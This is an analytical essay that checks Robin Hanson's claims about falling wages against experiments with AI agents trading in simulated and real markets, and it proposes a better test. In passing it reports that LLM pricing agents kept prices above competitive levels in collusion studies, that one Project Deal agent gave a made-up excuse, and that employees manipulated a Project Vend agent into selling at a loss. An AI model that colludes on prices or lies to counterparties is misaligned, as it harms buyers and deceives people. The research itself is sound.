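Competition lowers prices only if buyers notice the cheaper offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested buyers in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as live music, at the lowest price. An order was worth twice the average price of the dishes if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

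Each test had five runs. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored amenities. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

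All the models also favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom choosing the third. Suppose ten sellers charge 10 dollars for a contract and a newcomer charges 6 but replies second. If 90 percent of buyers take the first offer, the newcomer gets at most a tenth of the sales. The other sellers then have little reason to cut their prices and would gain more by paying for faster replies.

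This weakens the conclusion that rivals push the price of software labour down to its running cost, but perhaps only for a while. The models are more than a year old, and an owner could tell an agent to wait for three offers. The experiment also can't show where prices would settle, because the researchers generated the menu prices in advance and agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next.

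### Real goods and real money

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told AI agents what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave them no further help. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

The company ran the same market three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for higher asking prices.

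Hanson expects employers who can copy anyone to concentrate on the best few workers. The price gaps show why they would want to, but the employees hardly noticed the gaps and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run. Work will concentrate on the best agents only if customers can tell which ones are best.

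The price advantage also nearly disappears if everyone upgrades, because a seller's stronger model raises the price by $2.68 and a buyer's lowers it by $2.45. Each side has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but together they gain little unless it also leads to more deals.

These traders were colleagues selling things they no longer wanted, so a bad deal did them little harm. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent had to run a small shop in the company's lunchroom as a business. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. According to The Decoder, a news site, newer models made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate them. The shop wasn't fully exposed to the market either, because Anthropic had a partner act as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The tungsten cube sales matter for tests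 of Hanson's wage result because they show that a price near cost may mean only that the seller is easy to persuade.

### Whether agents find the market price

Scenario writers often work out an equilibrium and assume that traders will reach it. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people can reach it quickly, even when each knows only the most they should pay or the least they should accept. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiment with 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. The traders' private limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, and the equilibrium was six trades at $2. Each model traded for five rounds in ten separate runs. The table gives averages for the last round.

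| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread of prices around $2 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4 usually improved an offer by one cent and did not trade until the gap between buyer and seller had almost vanished. A round ended after 300 turns, and closing a 2-dollar gap one cent at a time takes 200 turns. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might therefore have produced more trades, but they point out that a slow market wastes gains in the meantime.

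The result weakens the case for assuming equilibrium in an agent economy, at least in markets with deadlines. It also counts against using these agents as stand-ins for people. Hanson's emulations would trade as people do, so an analyst can't use today's agents to predict how their markets would behave. Struski and colleagues recommend checking any simulation of people against human data where such data exist.

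### Whether more sellers bring prices down

Hanson's wage result requires prices to fall as copies enter a market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with two to five copies of a DeepSeek model, each selling a product that cost 1 dollar to make. They prompted the agents to care about future profits and had them set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each number of sellers.

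| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that many sellers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues report smaller excesses for the larger markets, including only 3 percent for five sellers, because they compare every price with 1.47 dollars, the competitive price for two. Under their own demand equation, the competitive price falls as sellers enter:

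competitive price = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − s),

where s is the share of customers who buy from each seller. With five sellers, s is about 0.2 and the price is about 1.31 dollars.

The formula also shows that this experiment could not have fully confirmed Hanson's conclusion. The products are modeled as slightly different from each other, so some customers stay with a more expensive seller. With unlimited sellers, s falls to zero, but the competitive price is still 1.25 dollars, a quarter above the production cost. The results support the direction of Hanson's claim from three sellers to five, although going from two to three raised the price.

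The choice of model and prompt mattered at least as much. In five runs with GPT-5-mini, two sellers charged $2.31 on average instead of $1.80. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the average to $1.04. That drop was more than twice as large as the price change from going from three sellers to five with the DeepSeek model.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) removed the differences between products, so the cheapest seller won every customer. In theory, even two sellers should then price almost at cost. When two agents set a price every round and could see each other's past prices, customers kept only 15 percent of the gains from trade. When the agents saw only summaries of their own results and changed their plans every 25 or 50 rounds, customers kept 95 percent. In a related market, either hiding the rival's price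 or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the excess price.

Adding sellers didn't reliably lower prices. Among agents that could see every past price, three sellers ended with an average price of 0.26, and four stayed at 0.36, the highest price allowed. Competition should have produced about 0.11. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once, so the difference between three and four sellers may be chance. In the three-seller market, the price repeatedly fell sharply towards the competitive level and then jumped back up. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) adds weak support. In that study, an agent learned to match a rival that always made the competitive choice, but two agents facing each other kept prices higher.

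Showing agents past prices had the opposite effect in a simulated job market. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) let agents spend each round bidding for work or training to improve their skills. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids, later winning bids averaged 61 percent of the client's budget, compared with 71 percent when it kept them secret. Pay fell in every version of the rules the researchers tried. Keeping prices up may be harder for many bidders competing for a stream of jobs than for two sellers.

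This result supports the claim that competition lowers pay for software workers, but it doesn't show how far pay would fall. The agents had no computing costs, so there was no running cost for pay to fall toward. The researchers also chose how much weight clients gave to price. When they raised it from 10 to 90 percent, bids from agents using their best prompt fell from 93 to 62 percent of the budget.

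### Results that come from the set-up

An experiment's conclusion can result mainly from its rules. Chiu and colleagues found that work became concentrated on a few agents when each could do several jobs at once, and that a wider variety of jobs reduced this concentration. The concentration matches Hanson's expectation, but the test used 100 simulated agents that chose their actions at random, so the matching and reputation rules produced the concentration, not any decision by an AI model.

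*Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025) is an extreme case. It reports increasing returns when agents form a network, but its model consists only of equations, with no language-model agents. One equation multiplies output by a term that grows with the square of the number of agents, so the increasing returns follow from that assumption. With the paper's own starting numbers, the term raises output by only about 0.3 percent.

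Training on human text can also produce results that look like economic laws. Hadfield and Koh note that language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of how people trade. An agent that undercuts a rival may be following an example it recognises, and might act differently in an unfamiliar market. In *Project Deal*, one agent apologised for a late reply with an invented excuse: "life got busy with moving into my new place".

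Researchers can check for this by disguising the situation. In four of their worlds, Zhang and Shang replaced the political words with neutral symbols, and the agents still competed for the right to assign work. This makes it less likely that words such as "leader" or "election" caused the competition. The agents might still have recognised an election from its rules, so a better check would use rules that don't resemble any familiar institution.

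### A better test of falling prices

Researchers could directly test the conclusion that the price of software labour falls to its running cost as independently owned copies enter the market. They could create a market for drafting short contracts and use a program to check the drafts, so that every accepted contract is equally good. Drafting one would cost the seller 3 dollars in computing. The buyers would be simple programs that pay up to 10 dollars and always choose the cheapest offer. If prices move in steps of 10 cents, competition should bring the price to about 3.10 dollars.

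Researchers should run the market with one, two, three, five, ten and twenty owners. Each owner's agent sets a price and can start as many copies as it has work for. With one owner, the price should stay near 10 dollars however many copies there are, because copies with the same owner have no reason to undercut each other. If a single owner's agents charge 4 dollars, they aren't pursuing profit, and low prices in the markets with more owners wouldn't be evidence of competition. Researchers should also test the market with simple programs that always undercut the cheapest rival. If their prices don't fall to 3.10 dollars, something is wrong with the market's rules.

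Sellers should see their rivals' prices in half of the runs, since that information made such a difference in Bichler and colleagues' results. The researchers should repeat everything with at least three families of models and several prompt wordings that don't mention competition or collusion. Each combination needs about 30 runs of 2,000 rounds. If one market in ten gets stuck at a high price, the chance of seeing no such market is 35 percent with ten runs but only 4 percent with 30.

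Before starting, the researchers should write down which results would count against Hanson's conclusion. One reasonable test is the average price over the last 200 rounds in markets with ten or twenty owners. The conclusion fails if that price is above 3.60 dollars, a fifth more than the running cost, in most runs with at least two of the model families. The buyers always find the cheapest offer, which favours his conclusion, so a failure would be strong evidence against it. If the conclusion holds, the experiment would need repeating with AI agents as buyers, since they may take the first offer. If prices fall only when sellers can't see their rivals' prices, the conclusion needs an extra assumption, because sellers in many real markets can see them.
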